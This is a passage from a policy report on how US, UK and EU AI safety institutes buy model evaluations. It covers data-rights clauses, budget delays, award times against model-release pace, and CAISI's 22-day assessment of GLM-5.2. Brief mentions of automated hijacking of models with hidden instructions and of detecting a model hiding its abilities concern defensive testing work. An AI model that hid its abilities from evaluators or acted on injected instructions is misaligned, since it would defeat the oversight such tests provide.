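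The contractor can also use, distribute and publish the new data, unless the contract forbids it. The contractor needs the agency's permission to claim copyright in most of this data, but not in a scientific article, even one that contains the data. A company could therefore write 200 secret questions for CAISI and publish them in a journal without breaking the standard clause.

The contractor keeps more control over confidential material that it developed with its own money. The government gets only "limited rights" in such data and generally can't disclose it outside the government without permission. "Restricted rights" set similar limits for privately developed software. Under the basic version of the clause, instead of delivering this material, the contractor can identify what it is withholding and describe what the material does.

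NIST could keep new questions secret with another clause, *52.227-17 Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007). The clause bars the contractor from using or releasing new data without written permission, and lets the government require the contractor to hand over the copyright. The contractor must also cover the government's costs if the material infringes someone else's rights, as it might if a question writer copied from a textbook.

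The *FAR Overhaul* still requires agencies to use the special-works clause when a contract mainly produces data for the government's internal use, or when they have a specific need to limit distribution. The law firm PilieroMazza, however, describes the clause as no longer prescribed. The overhaul's section on special works omits the clause, but the later list of required clauses includes it. The disagreement matters little for CAISI, because a Commerce Department rule, *1327.404-4 Contractor's release, publication, and use of data*, lets contracting officers, including NIST's, limit what a contractor does with new data "in appropriate cases".

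Universities are harder to restrict. In a contract for unclassified basic or applied research, an agency can't limit how a university reports its results unless a statute allows it. If CAISI hired a university to study how well models answer virology questions, the researchers could publish their findings and perhaps the questions too. CAISI could avoid this problem by paying the university to develop the method and a company to write the secret questions.

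For existing commercial software, the government normally accepts the licence that other customers get, provided the licence is lawful and meets its needs. NIST classed its chemistry and biology evaluations as commercial services, which let it use simplified purchasing procedures. Any contract that requires a supplier to produce data must still set out each side's rights in that data, so the classification doesn't decide who can reuse the questions.

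Federal agencies have been using an interim version of these rules, and the council that writes the regulation proposed a permanent version of the data-rights part on 18 September 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). GSA noted that the interim text leaves out a policy statement on balancing the government's need for data against contractors' interests. Suppliers can therefore no longer cite that statement when an agency asks for more rights than it needs.

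### Grants, CRADAs and other transactions

A US grant or cooperative agreement leaves more control with the recipient. Under the general federal grant rules, a university can own the copyright in a benchmark it develops. The agency gets a free licence to reproduce, publish and use the benchmark for federal purposes, and can authorise others to do the same. That permission would probably cover a CAISI contractor, but it is less clear whether it would cover an allied institute running its own tests.

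Inventions come under a separate law, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. It lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses own inventions they make with federal money under a grant or contract. The government gets a free licence and can, in limited circumstances, require the owner to license the invention to others. The Act matters little for test questions, which are protected by copyright and secrecy rather than patents, but it could matter for a new technique, such as a way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities.

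The CRADA statute is also mainly about inventions. The government keeps at least a free licence to use inventions from the joint work, but the partners have to negotiate who can reuse a new set of questions. Scale AI, for example, can probably sell access to its private DualChem questions unless its CRADA forbids it.

The parties to an other transaction can negotiate all of these rights, though an agency can prepare standard options in advance. The Energy Department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612*, for its Genesis Mission on AI in science, offers a choice between an "open" and a "proprietary" appendix on data rights. The *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a physics laboratory that the department funds, contains an open clause that lets the recipient claim copyright in new data without approval but gives the government unlimited rights in all data that the recipient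 delivers. As worded, the clause seems to give the government those rights even in delivered data that the recipient already had.

### British and EU terms

In Britain, the author of a commissioned work, or the author's employer, normally owns the copyright unless a contract transfers it. Government contracts usually transfer it. Under the Crown Commercial Service's standard terms for orders, the buyer owns new intellectual property. The supplier keeps its existing material but gives the buyer a permanent licence to use, change and sublicense it as far as the finished work requires. On these terms, UK AISI would own the new questions in a benchmark it commissioned, and the supplier couldn't sell them to a developer without permission.

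The British government's model grant agreement gives the recipient ownership of what it creates and gives the government a licence. This suits open research, but not a test that must stay secret.

The European Commission's standard service contract gives the EU ownership of results produced for it, along with a licence to use any older material in them. The contractor generally needs permission to publish the results.

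| Instrument | Who owns new material | Who may publish it | Who may reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contract, general clause | Usually the contractor, but it needs permission to claim copyright in most material | Government and contractor | Government and contractor |
| US contract, special-works clause | Government, if it requires the contractor to hand over the copyright | Government; contractor with permission | Government; contractor with permission |
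| US commercial software licence | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor; government as the licence allows |
| US grant or cooperative agreement | Recipient | Recipient; government for federal purposes | Recipient; government for federal purposes |
| CRADA | As agreed | As agreed, within the statute's confidentiality rules | As agreed; government has a licence to inventions |
| Other transaction | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed |
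| UK contract or order, standard terms | Government | Government; supplier with permission | Government; supplier with permission |
| UK grant, model terms | Recipient | Recipient; government under its licence | Recipient; government under its licence |
| EU service contract, standard terms | EU | Commission; contractor with permission | Commission; contractor with permission |

These are starting points, and a particular agreement can change most of them.

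### Private questions, open software

The European Commission wanted the EU AI Office's new tests to be "private to the Commission". The Office needs much weaker rights to the existing public tests that its contractors also supply. An open licence may let it run and adapt them, and because they are public, it can easily compare its results with other laboratories' scores.

The private tests show whether those public scores reflect a model's ability. If a model gets 80% on a public virology test and 55% on an equally difficult private one, the public questions may have been in its training data. The Office can make this comparison only while the private questions stay secret.

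A regulator may find it hard to keep test questions secret. If the Commission restricted a model because of its result on a private test, the developer would probably ask to see the questions in order to challenge that result. The Commission could disclose a sample and stop using those questions, but it would then need to replace them.

Strict privacy can also make governments pay twice for similar tests. SecureBio writes biology tests for the EU consortium and has an agreement with CAISI. If only the Commission can use the new questions SecureBio writes for the EU, CAISI may have to pay the same specialists to write similar ones. A narrower rule could ban publication and sale to developers but let allied institutes use the questions. This would save money, but more people would see the questions, and a leak from one institute would spoil the test for all of them.

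UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Inspect gives a model questions or tasks and any tools it needs, then scores the results. A developer can read all of Inspect's code without learning any of the questions in UK AISI's private tests.

Open software also makes private tests easier to share. If UK AISI wants CAISI to run a test built for Inspect, it can send the questions without negotiating a software licence. UK AISI can also replace a supplier more easily, since any competitor can learn to use Inspect for free. But the grader for a particular test may contain the correct answers or a detailed marking scheme, in which case UK AISI would have to keep it as secret as the questions.

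### An example with 1,200 questions

Suppose CAISI hires a company that used its own money to develop a private set of 1,000 chemistry questions and the software to grade them. The company writes 200 new secret questions for CAISI, which wants to share the complete test with UK AISI.

NIST can ask each bidder to list the material in which the government would get less than unlimited rights (Federal Register, 2026). The company lists its old questions and the grader. Under the basic version of the general clause, it can then withhold both and deliver only the new questions, which make up one-sixth of the test.

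NIST can require the rest by adding two standard alternates to the clause, one for limited-rights data and one for restricted software. The usual definition of limited-rights data covers confidential data about privately developed "items, components, or processes", which describes engine parts better than chemistry test questions. NIST should probably also adopt the broader definition available to agencies, which drops this condition.

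The table compares this contract with an other transaction that uses the Energy Department's open clause.

| Material | Contract with the general clause and both alternates | Other transaction with the open clause |
|---|---|---|
| 200 new questions | CAISI may keep them, alter them and give them to UK AISI | The same |
| 1,000 old questions | CAISI may keep them and probably alter them, but may give them to UK AISI only if the contract allows it or the company agrees | If the company delivers them, CAISI may keep them, alter them and give them to UK AISI |
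| Grading software | CAISI may keep and alter it for its own use, but needs an extra term or permission to give it to UK AISI | If the company delivers it and "data" includes software, CAISI may keep it, alter it and give it to UK AISI |

Under the contract, NIST can write exceptions into the notice that limits the use of the old questions. One of the regulation's suggested exceptions permits release to a foreign government "for information or evaluation" if this serves US interests. Because "evaluation" may only mean examining the material, not using it to test an AI model, NIST would be safer stating that UK AISI may run the questions on models. The standard notice for software has no exception for foreign governments, so NIST would have to negotiate one or use a grader built on Inspect.

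The other transaction appears to give CAISI broader rights, but CAISI could receive less material, because the company would have good reason not to deliver its old questions on those terms. The company might instead offer to run the questions itself and report the scores, or ask for the proprietary appendix.

Neither arrangement keeps the new questions secret, because the company can still publish them or sell them to a developer. NIST could prevent this by applying the special-works clause to the 200 new questions and the general clause to everything else. The regulation allows two data-rights clauses in one contract if the contract states which work each clause covers.

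The company also has to label its old material correctly. If it delivers the 1,000 questions without a restrictive notice, the government can treat them as unlimited-rights data. The company has six months to ask for permission to add the notice, but only if the government hasn't already shared the questions outside the government without restrictions. NIST takes a similar approach before any contract exists. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference*, a notice asking companies about computing services for CAISI, NIST warned that it would assume unlimited rights in unmarked technical data.

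The two sides might also disagree about which questions are new. Minor modifications to the company's private material remain under limited rights. If the company only changes the name of a chemical in an old question, it can probably still claim the question as its own, but CAISI has a better claim to unlimited rights if the company writes a different problem on the same topic. They can prevent this dispute by agreeing on a list of the old questions before work starts.

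CAISI may later need something it didn't order, such as the experts' draft answers. Another standard clause lets the government order additional data from the work for up to three years after it accepts the final deliverables, though it must pay the contractor to prepare and deliver the data.

### Do negotiations over rights delay awards?

Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review, including Commerce, said that settling data ownership and intellectual property rights made it harder to buy AI. Staff on Maven, the military image-analysis programme, had trouble deciding before the award which rights they would need to keep later purchases competitive. Even after a two-day meeting of legal, programme and contracting staff, they wanted more training on the clauses.

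This shows that handling data rights takes time and expertise, but not how many days it adds to the award process. No public evidence links data rights to the slow parts of UK AISI's contract with Deloitte or NIST's chemistry and biology agreements.

Subcontractors could cause a delay even after the main contractor has accepted the terms. Under the general clause, the contractor must obtain the necessary rights from everyone it hires. If a laboratory refuses, the contractor must tell the agency and can't award the subcontract without written authorisation. An uplift study that depends on that laboratory would be delayed.

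If the government considers a contractor's restrictive label unjustified, it normally has to give the contractor 60 days to defend the label before it can ignore it. If the contractor does so and the government rejects the defence, the contractor has another 90 days to sue. CAISI might therefore have to wait 150 days, plus the time it needs to decide, before it could share the disputed questions, which is longer than NIST took to award its chemistry and biology agreements. If the contractor sues, CAISI would have to wait until the case ends.

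Agencies can avoid some of this by publishing the proposed rights with the tender, so that bidders can price them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to standardise data-ownership terms across AI contracts where possible. Choosing between two prepared appendices, like the Energy Department's, should also be quicker than drafting new terms for every award.

A time limit on secrecy could make agreement easier. American rules let a special-works contract specify when the contractor may start reusing the material. CAISI could ask for two years of secrecy and then let the company sell the questions. By then, many may be too easy to be worth keeping secret. CAISI would need a longer period for questions that reveal dangerous information, because that danger doesn't disappear when models get better at answering them.

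## How do budget gaps and reorganisations delay the work?

The Antideficiency Act generally bars US officials from committing money before Congress appropriates it, so an agency can choose a supplier and agree the terms but still be unable to sign. The federal financial year begins on 1 October, and Congress often misses that date. In 2025 much of the government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. The act that funds NIST didn't become law until 114 days into the financial year, on 23 January 2026 (the date given in fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*).

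### When Congress is late

Congress usually fills the gap with a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at roughly last year's rate. Agencies generally can't start new programmes under one unless Congress grants an exception, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains. Another order for chemistry questions would probably count as continuing CAISI's existing work, but a first programme of laboratory uplift studies might not.

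The resolution in force in autumn 2026 also limited the money available. It covered the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. CAISI's usual $10 million a year comes to about $2 million for that period, slightly less than the maximum value of the cyber order NIST placed with Analygence in 2025. NIST may be able to draw on other funds, but a cautious budget officer would still delay a large order until the full-year amount was known.

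If Congress passes neither a budget nor a continuing resolution, agencies without other money have to shut down. They send many employees home and pause routine contract actions, which normally delays any award not yet signed. A supplier with a signed contract can often keep working if the agency has already committed the money. But there may be nobody at the agency to approve a change, process an invoice or, in CAISI's case, check whether a new hacking task works.

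Many appropriations also expire on 30 September, and an agency can't use the money for new work if it hasn't committed it by then. This encourages a rush of contracts in late summer. NIST has more freedom, because Congress has usually put no time limit on its main research money. Money left over from an earlier year can keep some work going during a shutdown.

Even after Congress passes a budget, an agency may not be able to spend all of it at once. A 2025 NIST timeline showed the agency's spending plan going to the Commerce Department and the White House budget office, then to Congress for approval, before the funds reached NIST. In March, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) marked the next year's plan as under executive branch review. Gates and Szakal used the same label on 16 June, 144 days after the 2026 budget became law. The label may describe a stage in the process rather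 than the plan's status that day, and NIST could presumably spend some money in the meantime.

### CAISI's budget

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set the 2026 amount in a statement that accompanied the budget. The statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI, so it set no minimum for CAISI.

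| Financial year | How Congress funded NIST | NIST's research budget | CAISI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Continuing resolution for the full year | $857 million | $10 million |
| 2026 | Full-year act, signed on 23 January 2026 | About $1.2 billion | $10 million |
| 2027 | Continuing resolution to 11 December 2026; no full-year act by 30 November | Largely the 2026 rate | About $10 million a year while the 2026 rate continues |

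The 2027 budget may be very late. By the end of October the House had passed three of its 12 spending bills, not including NIST's (Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026)), and the Senate had passed none. The White House then asked Congress for exceptions to a further continuing resolution running until 31 March 2027 (law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026)). Under that resolution, CAISI would spend half the financial year at the old funding rate. The exceptions Akin described were for much larger programmes, such as NASA's return to the Moon and the Navy's submarines.

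Some members of Congress want to give CAISI much more money. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year, and Obernolte has said the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI needed. The bill comes from the House science committee, so even if it passes, the centre would probably still depend on annual spending bills for its funding.

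Estimates of UK AISI's funding lead over CAISI vary. The one-eighth ratio reported by the Associated Press implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, or a little under $60 million, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. On either estimate, an unexpected $2 million contract is a much bigger problem for CAISI than for UK AISI.

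### The chemistry and biology purchase

CAISI's purchase of chemistry and biology evaluations started slowly. Within seven months it ran into an approval requirement, a renaming and a shutdown, but there is direct evidence only that the approval requirement was an obstacle.

Executive Order 14222, signed on 26 February 2025, directed agencies to review their contracts and grants and tighten the rules for signing new ones, working with teams from the Department of Government Efficiency. In its first notice for the purchase, published five weeks later, NIST told suppliers that it didn't yet have all the approvals connected with the order and couldn't make an award without them. It said it might have to cancel the purchase, in which case it wouldn't pay for their bids.

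NIST must have obtained the approvals by 14 August, when it signed the agreements, but it hasn't published the date it received them. If they arrived before the final bid deadline of 17 June, they may not have delayed the award. If they arrived in August, waiting for them could account for some of the 58 days between the deadline and the signing, though NIST also needed part of that time to assess the bids. The late revision of the work statement more visibly delayed the award, because NIST reopened bidding for it. Nothing public connects that revision to the executive order.

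The warning may also have discouraged some small testing firms from bidding, since they would have had to spend weeks on a bid for work that another part of the government could stop. NIST hasn't published the number of bids it received, so there is no way to check.

NIST changed the work statement and the main contact for bidders days before the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in early June. The renaming and the earlier changes might have had the same cause, such as new priorities or a departing official. But NIST was the legal buyer before and after the renaming, so the new name was no reason to start again. In Britain, DSIT signed Deloitte's £950,000 contract in the same month that it renamed its own institute, and there is no sign that the renaming delayed the signature.

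SecureBio's order took effect on 17 October, the 17th day of the shutdown. This was 64 days after the agreements, and the shutdown can't have caused the first 48 days of that delay because the government was still open. NIST may have spent that time defining the work or seeking another approval.

It is also odd that the order took effect while the government was closed. The order number listed by Federal Compass has "26" where federal order numbers show the financial year, so NIST probably issued it on or after 1 October. The most likely explanation is that NIST paid with money left from an earlier year. An official could also have completed the paperwork after the shutdown and given the order an earlier effective date. In either case, SecureBio could have started on time, but fewer people at CAISI would have been there to answer its questions.

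NIST avoided the two partial shutdowns that followed. It had its full-year budget by the time the four-day shutdown ended on 3 February 2026, and the 76-day shutdown that began on 14 February affected only the Department of Homeland Security.

### Changes of leadership

CAISI has also lost leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An acting director with another full-time job has less time to decide whether the next $300,000 goes to biology or cyber tests, although contracting officers can still sign orders without a permanent director.

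Experienced government staff matter even more to outside testers, because those staff write the specifications and check the finished work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July that such experts are hard to recruit because companies pay them more. Contractors can do some of this work, but if nobody at CAISI can tell whether a virology question is good, a larger contract could produce more bad questions.

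Political disputes have also affected what CAISI can publish. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, and to take down the announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The halt may not have covered every report, since NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. Testing continued inside the government, so the instruction did not necessarily delay any contractor, but it made it harder for outside experts to find mistakes in the tests.

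### Did the Super Intelligence Force change anything?

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. None of the other members named in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) comes from the Commerce Department or NIST. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group reports to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

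The executive order on "Super Intelligence" came on 29 September, five days before the Force, and NIST was using CAISI's new name, CAISSI, on 30 September. The name therefore didn't come from the Force. There is no good evidence that NIST used it before the order.

The centre still formally belongs to NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press in November that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Together with the reported plan to move three senior officials there, this could shift control of the centre's work without a formal reorganisation. If the three officials stop supervising outside testers, CAISI will need other people to do it.

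There is also no sign of a larger budget. The Force works under existing legal powers, and only Congress can appropriate more money. Some people hope that White House attention will lead Congress to do so.

The change of name from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" shouldn't create new paperwork for existing suppliers. Agencies don't have to alter earlier contracts or grants, according to the order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. New tenders will probably use the new wording, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. A testing company that searches procurement notices only for "artificial intelligence" could miss one.

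### Britain's 31 March

Four of UK AISI's outside contracts, including Capgemini's and the Evaluation Sourcing Fund, ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British financial year. Together they were worth up to £11.6 million. According to DSIT, Faculty had four and a half months for its safeguards work. A research contract that began in December lasted 102 days.

A British department usually needs a supplier to finish work before 31 March if it wants to use that year's money, partly because British accounting rules generally charge a service to the year in which the supplier delivers it. US budget law counts the money when the agency signs the contract, so an agency with money left in September can use it for services that continue into the next year.

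In 2025, that date also ended a spending settlement that had set departments' budgets for three years. When DSIT hired Capgemini in April 2024, it didn't yet know its budget for the following year. Contracts can still run past the year-end, as Deloitte's 12-month contract and the National Physical Laboratory's four-year one do.

Britain's next settlement, announced in June 2025, covers day-to-day spending until March 2029 and investment until March 2030. This should make longer contracts easier to plan, though ministers can revise the budgets and Parliament still approves spending every year. Parliament also approves some money in advance, so departments can keep working in April while they wait for the full amount. Britain therefore avoids American-style shutdowns, but UK AISI can still lose months if it lets one contract end before arranging the next.

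### The EU's seven-year programmes

The EU sets its budget in seven-year periods. Its Digital Europe programme, which funds the use of digital technology, runs from 2021 to 2027 and probably paid for the AI Office's €9 million tender. The Commission first adopts a work programme that lists what it intends to fund, then commits money from the annual budgets. This gives suppliers early warning, but an urgent new type of test may have to wait if it doesn't fit the work programme.

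A late annual budget is less disruptive in the EU than in the United States, because the EU can generally spend one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month until the new one passes. That keeps existing work going but leaves little room for a large new contract in January.

The end of the EU's seven-year budget period matters more, because the Commission will need a new source of money for contracts it signs from 2028. The AI Office's known testing contract lasts three years, until about the beginning of 2029, but the Commission can keep paying from money it committed before Digital Europe ends. It has proposed moving Digital Europe's work into a larger competitiveness fund, but the member states and the European Parliament have to approve the fund first.

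### Ways to keep the work going

Money that doesn't expire is the simplest protection, because an agency can sign a contract when the specification is ready instead of rushing to meet a September deadline. NIST already has much of this protection, but it doesn't make CAISI's budget larger, and the spending plan may still need approval.

An option year lets an agency continue with the same supplier on terms they have already agreed. The agency still needs money when it orders more work, so the renewal date matters. CAISI's chemistry and biology agreements come up for renewal in August, when NIST normally has its full budget for the year. An option due on 5 October 2025 could have lapsed during the shutdown. The agency can also decline to use an option, so the supplier has no guarantee of further work.

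An agency can also commit this year's money to services that run into the next, which is often called forward funding. US law allows this for up to 12 months for many services. If NIST had committed the whole $2.1 million to Analygence's cyber order in September 2025, the company could have worked for a year whatever Congress did. But this would have used about a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. If Analygence spent the money evenly, the known commitment of $813,700 would have lasted until about 20 January 2026, three days before NIST's budget became law. NIST may have added more later.

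An agency can shorten the delay from a budget gap by preparing during it. A US agency can run a competition before the money arrives and make the contract conditional on an appropriation. It can seek internal approvals while bidding is under way, as NIST did. The supplier takes more of the risk, since it can't count on being paid until the money is available. A large consultancy can usually accept that, but a five-person biology team might reasonably ask NIST to get the approvals first.

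None of these methods prevents another reorganisation. Obernolte's bill would write CAISI into law, which would make the centre harder to abolish. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency. The White House has already removed one director after four days, and the law wouldn't necessarily stop it from doing so again.

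## How do award times compare with the gap between model releases?

Where the starting date is known, governments have taken about four to seven months to award a competed contract for AI testing. In the same years, a new model took the lead on one widely used index of AI capability about every seven weeks. The leader can therefore change several times before a government awards a single contract. How much harm this does depends on what the government is buying and how long the finished tests stay useful.

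### The dated purchases

The US government's official measure of lead time, procurement administrative lead time, starts when the agency issues its formal request for bids, not at the first public notice. CAISI's chemistry and biology agreements took 114 days by that measure but 134 days from the first notice, which NIST published 20 days before the full request.

The time from the bid deadline to the award shows how long the buyer took to choose. For a pre-arranged agreement, the time from the award to the first order also matters, because nobody has to do any work until that order is placed.

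| Purchase | First notice to award | Bid deadline to award | Award to first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI chemistry and biology tender | 181 days | 150 days | Not applicable |
| CAISI chemistry and biology agreements | 134 days | 58 days | 64 days |
| EU AI Office testing tender, fifth lot | Probably no more than 205 days | Probably no more than 159 days | Unknown |
| UK AISI order for the Evaluation Sourcing Fund | Unknown | 12 days | Not applicable |
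| UK AISI order on infrastructure risks | Unknown | 14 days | Not applicable |
| UK AISI order on safeguards | Unknown | 30 days | Not applicable |
| Alignment Project grants | 205 days | 163 days | Not applicable |
| UK AISI direct award to Mila | At least 40 days | No competition | Not applicable |
| UK AISI direct award to Avella | At most 20 days | No competition | Not applicable |

The three UK orders were placed through a dynamic purchasing system (DPS) and have much shorter recorded times than the other awards. The 12 days for the fund's order and 14 days for the infrastructure order cover only the last part of each purchase, because Contracts Finder gives no opening date for the first and DSIT gives none for the second. If DSIT allowed the legal minimum of ten days for bids, the full times were at least 22 and 24 days, plus the time officials spent writing the specification.

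The middle column gives the fair comparison. NIST took almost twice as long to choose its suppliers as DSIT took for the slowest of its three orders, though DSIT's orders were for smaller or simpler work.

The sample is small and leaves out some of the most useful cases. DSIT published only the award dates for its orders with Rethink Priorities and Prolific, and NIST's order with Analygence has no public invitation date. The table also leaves out purchases that never reached an award, such as DSIT's planned framework. Including them would make contracting look slower, but without an award date, there is no award time to calculate.

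### How often does the leader change?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

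A later dataset from Epoch AI, which uses scores as of 1 September 2026, gives the following recent leaders.

| Model | Release date | Index score | Days until the next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
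| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | At most 86 |

The lead changed hands more slowly in the summer of 2026, when Claude Fable 5 held one of the longest leads since GPT-4's. That lead ended no later than 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167. OpenAI has since released another flagship, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares with a newer version of Fable.

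Some of these changes are too small to matter to a tester. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. Epoch AI says several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The scores also change a little when Epoch AI adds benchmarks. In its earlier analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was still slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.

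Counting only changes of leader, however, greatly understates how many models an institute might want to test. No model took the lead in July 2026, yet Epoch AI's dataset has 12 models released that month, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Releases can also be frequent within a single product line. Anthropic released seven versions of Claude Opus between 22 May 2025 and 24 July 2026, one every 71 days on average.

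### What changed during each purchase?

The table shows how many models took the top score between two dates in each purchase, and how far that score rose, based on Epoch AI's September data. The EU row uses the end of January 2026 as the signing date, which is the latest the Commission is likely to have signed the contract for the fifth lot.

| Period | New leaders | Rise in the best score |
|---|---|---|
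| UK AISI tender, 13 August 2024 to 10 February 2025 | 2 | 12.7 points |
| CAISI agreements, first notice to first order, 2 April to 17 October 2025 | 4 | 5.7 points |
| EU testing tender, 10 July 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 4 | 7.6 points |
| UK AISI safeguards order, 16 September to 16 October 2024 | 0 | None |
| UK AISI infrastructure order, 5 to 19 December 2025 | 1 | 2.0 points |

If we measure NIST's purchase from the full request on 22 April, the number of new leading models falls from four to three, because OpenAI had already released o3 on 16 April.

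Of the three long purchases, the UK tender had the fewest new leaders but by far the largest rise in the best score. The two new leaders were o1-mini and o1, early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so nearly a year's worth of normal progress happened in the six months that DSIT's bidders waited. Chemistry questions set at the right difficulty for the best model of August 2024 might have been too easy by the time Deloitte signed.

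UK AISI could presumably deal with this by using the detailed guidance DSIT had promised Deloitte to ask for harder questions than it had in mind when it advertised the work. The institute would still go six months without the tests, but the tests wouldn't be six months out of date. A buyer that fixes the exact questions or difficulty in the tender notice would get tests that are both late and out of date.

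Even when an award is quick, it is hard to avoid a model release altogether. DSIT took only 14 days to choose RAND Europe for the December 2025 order, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro partway through. The release probably did no harm, because RAND Europe's work didn't depend on one model.

### CAISI's search for a host

CAISI has tried to buy hosting for open-weight models, a service that depends much more on speed. It needs machines to run these models before it can test them. On 24 February 2026, NIST asked companies whether they could host the models for CAISI. It wanted a supplier that could support a new model "within the first few business days" after its release.

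Other requirements would protect the quality of the tests. The host would need a checklist to confirm that it was running each model correctly, since a faulty setup can lower the model's scores. The host also couldn't keep any record of what CAISI sent to the models, so secret test questions wouldn't accumulate on a company's servers. CAISI also wanted to increase its use quickly without reserving all the computing capacity in advance.

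NIST changed the request on 10 March, the day the first responses were due, and gave companies until 16 March to answer. The revised notice asked for direct access to the processors so that CAISI could run its own software on them. It also added security rules and required all the equipment and data to stay in the United States. These changes probably ruled out some ordinary hosting companies that could have met the February terms.

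The notice was market research, so NIST wasn't yet inviting bids. It expected to request quotations by the end of March and sign a contract by the end of June, 126 days after the first notice. That would have been slightly faster than the chemistry and biology agreements. Hansen, of the technology news site MeriTalk, reported that NIST might reserve the work for small businesses.

NIST doesn't appear to have published the request for quotations or an award. It may have dropped the purchase, placed an order under an existing contract, or signed an agreement that isn't in the public records yet.

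Three new models took the lead on Epoch AI's index between the February notice and the end of June. More importantly, companies released at least five open-weight models in that time, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two versions of Kimi. Once signed, a hosting contract would cover every later model, so the planned four months of contracting would delay tests only until then. In the meantime, CAISI had to run new models some other way.

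### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 22 days

CAISI quickly tested the last of those five models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters, or 1.51 terabytes, which is far too large for an ordinary computer. Z.ai released the full model for download on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

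CAISI downloaded the model and ran a compressed version on its own cloud-based servers instead of using an outside company's hosted copy, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that the setup worked. CAISI may have rented the processors through the purchase it had advertised in February, since the revised notice asked for direct access to them, but it could equally have used capacity it already had.

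Either way, CAISI finished in about a sixth of the time that NIST had planned for the hosting purchase. In those three weeks, it ran nine tests of software engineering, hacking, science and mathematics, tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with hidden instructions, and checked how often the model would help with dangerous requests. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

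The assessment was fast because most of the tests already existed and computers could score them. Some were public, and CAISI had built others and kept them private. CAISI also had a program that automatically searched for new ways to hijack each model, work that might otherwise have needed human red-teamers.

CAISI's biology test of dangerous requests measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. To check correctness, CAISI would have needed specialists or a marking scheme written by them. The published report includes no results from such a check, though CAISI may have run one privately.

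Even 22 days is long by 2026 standards. The day before CAISI published its findings, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores about five points higher than GLM-5.2 on Epoch AI's index.

### Does contracting time matter if the tests are ready?

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is good evidence for an objection to all of these comparisons. An institute doesn't sign a new contract for each model. If it buys its tests well ahead, it can run them within days of a release, even if the purchase took six months.

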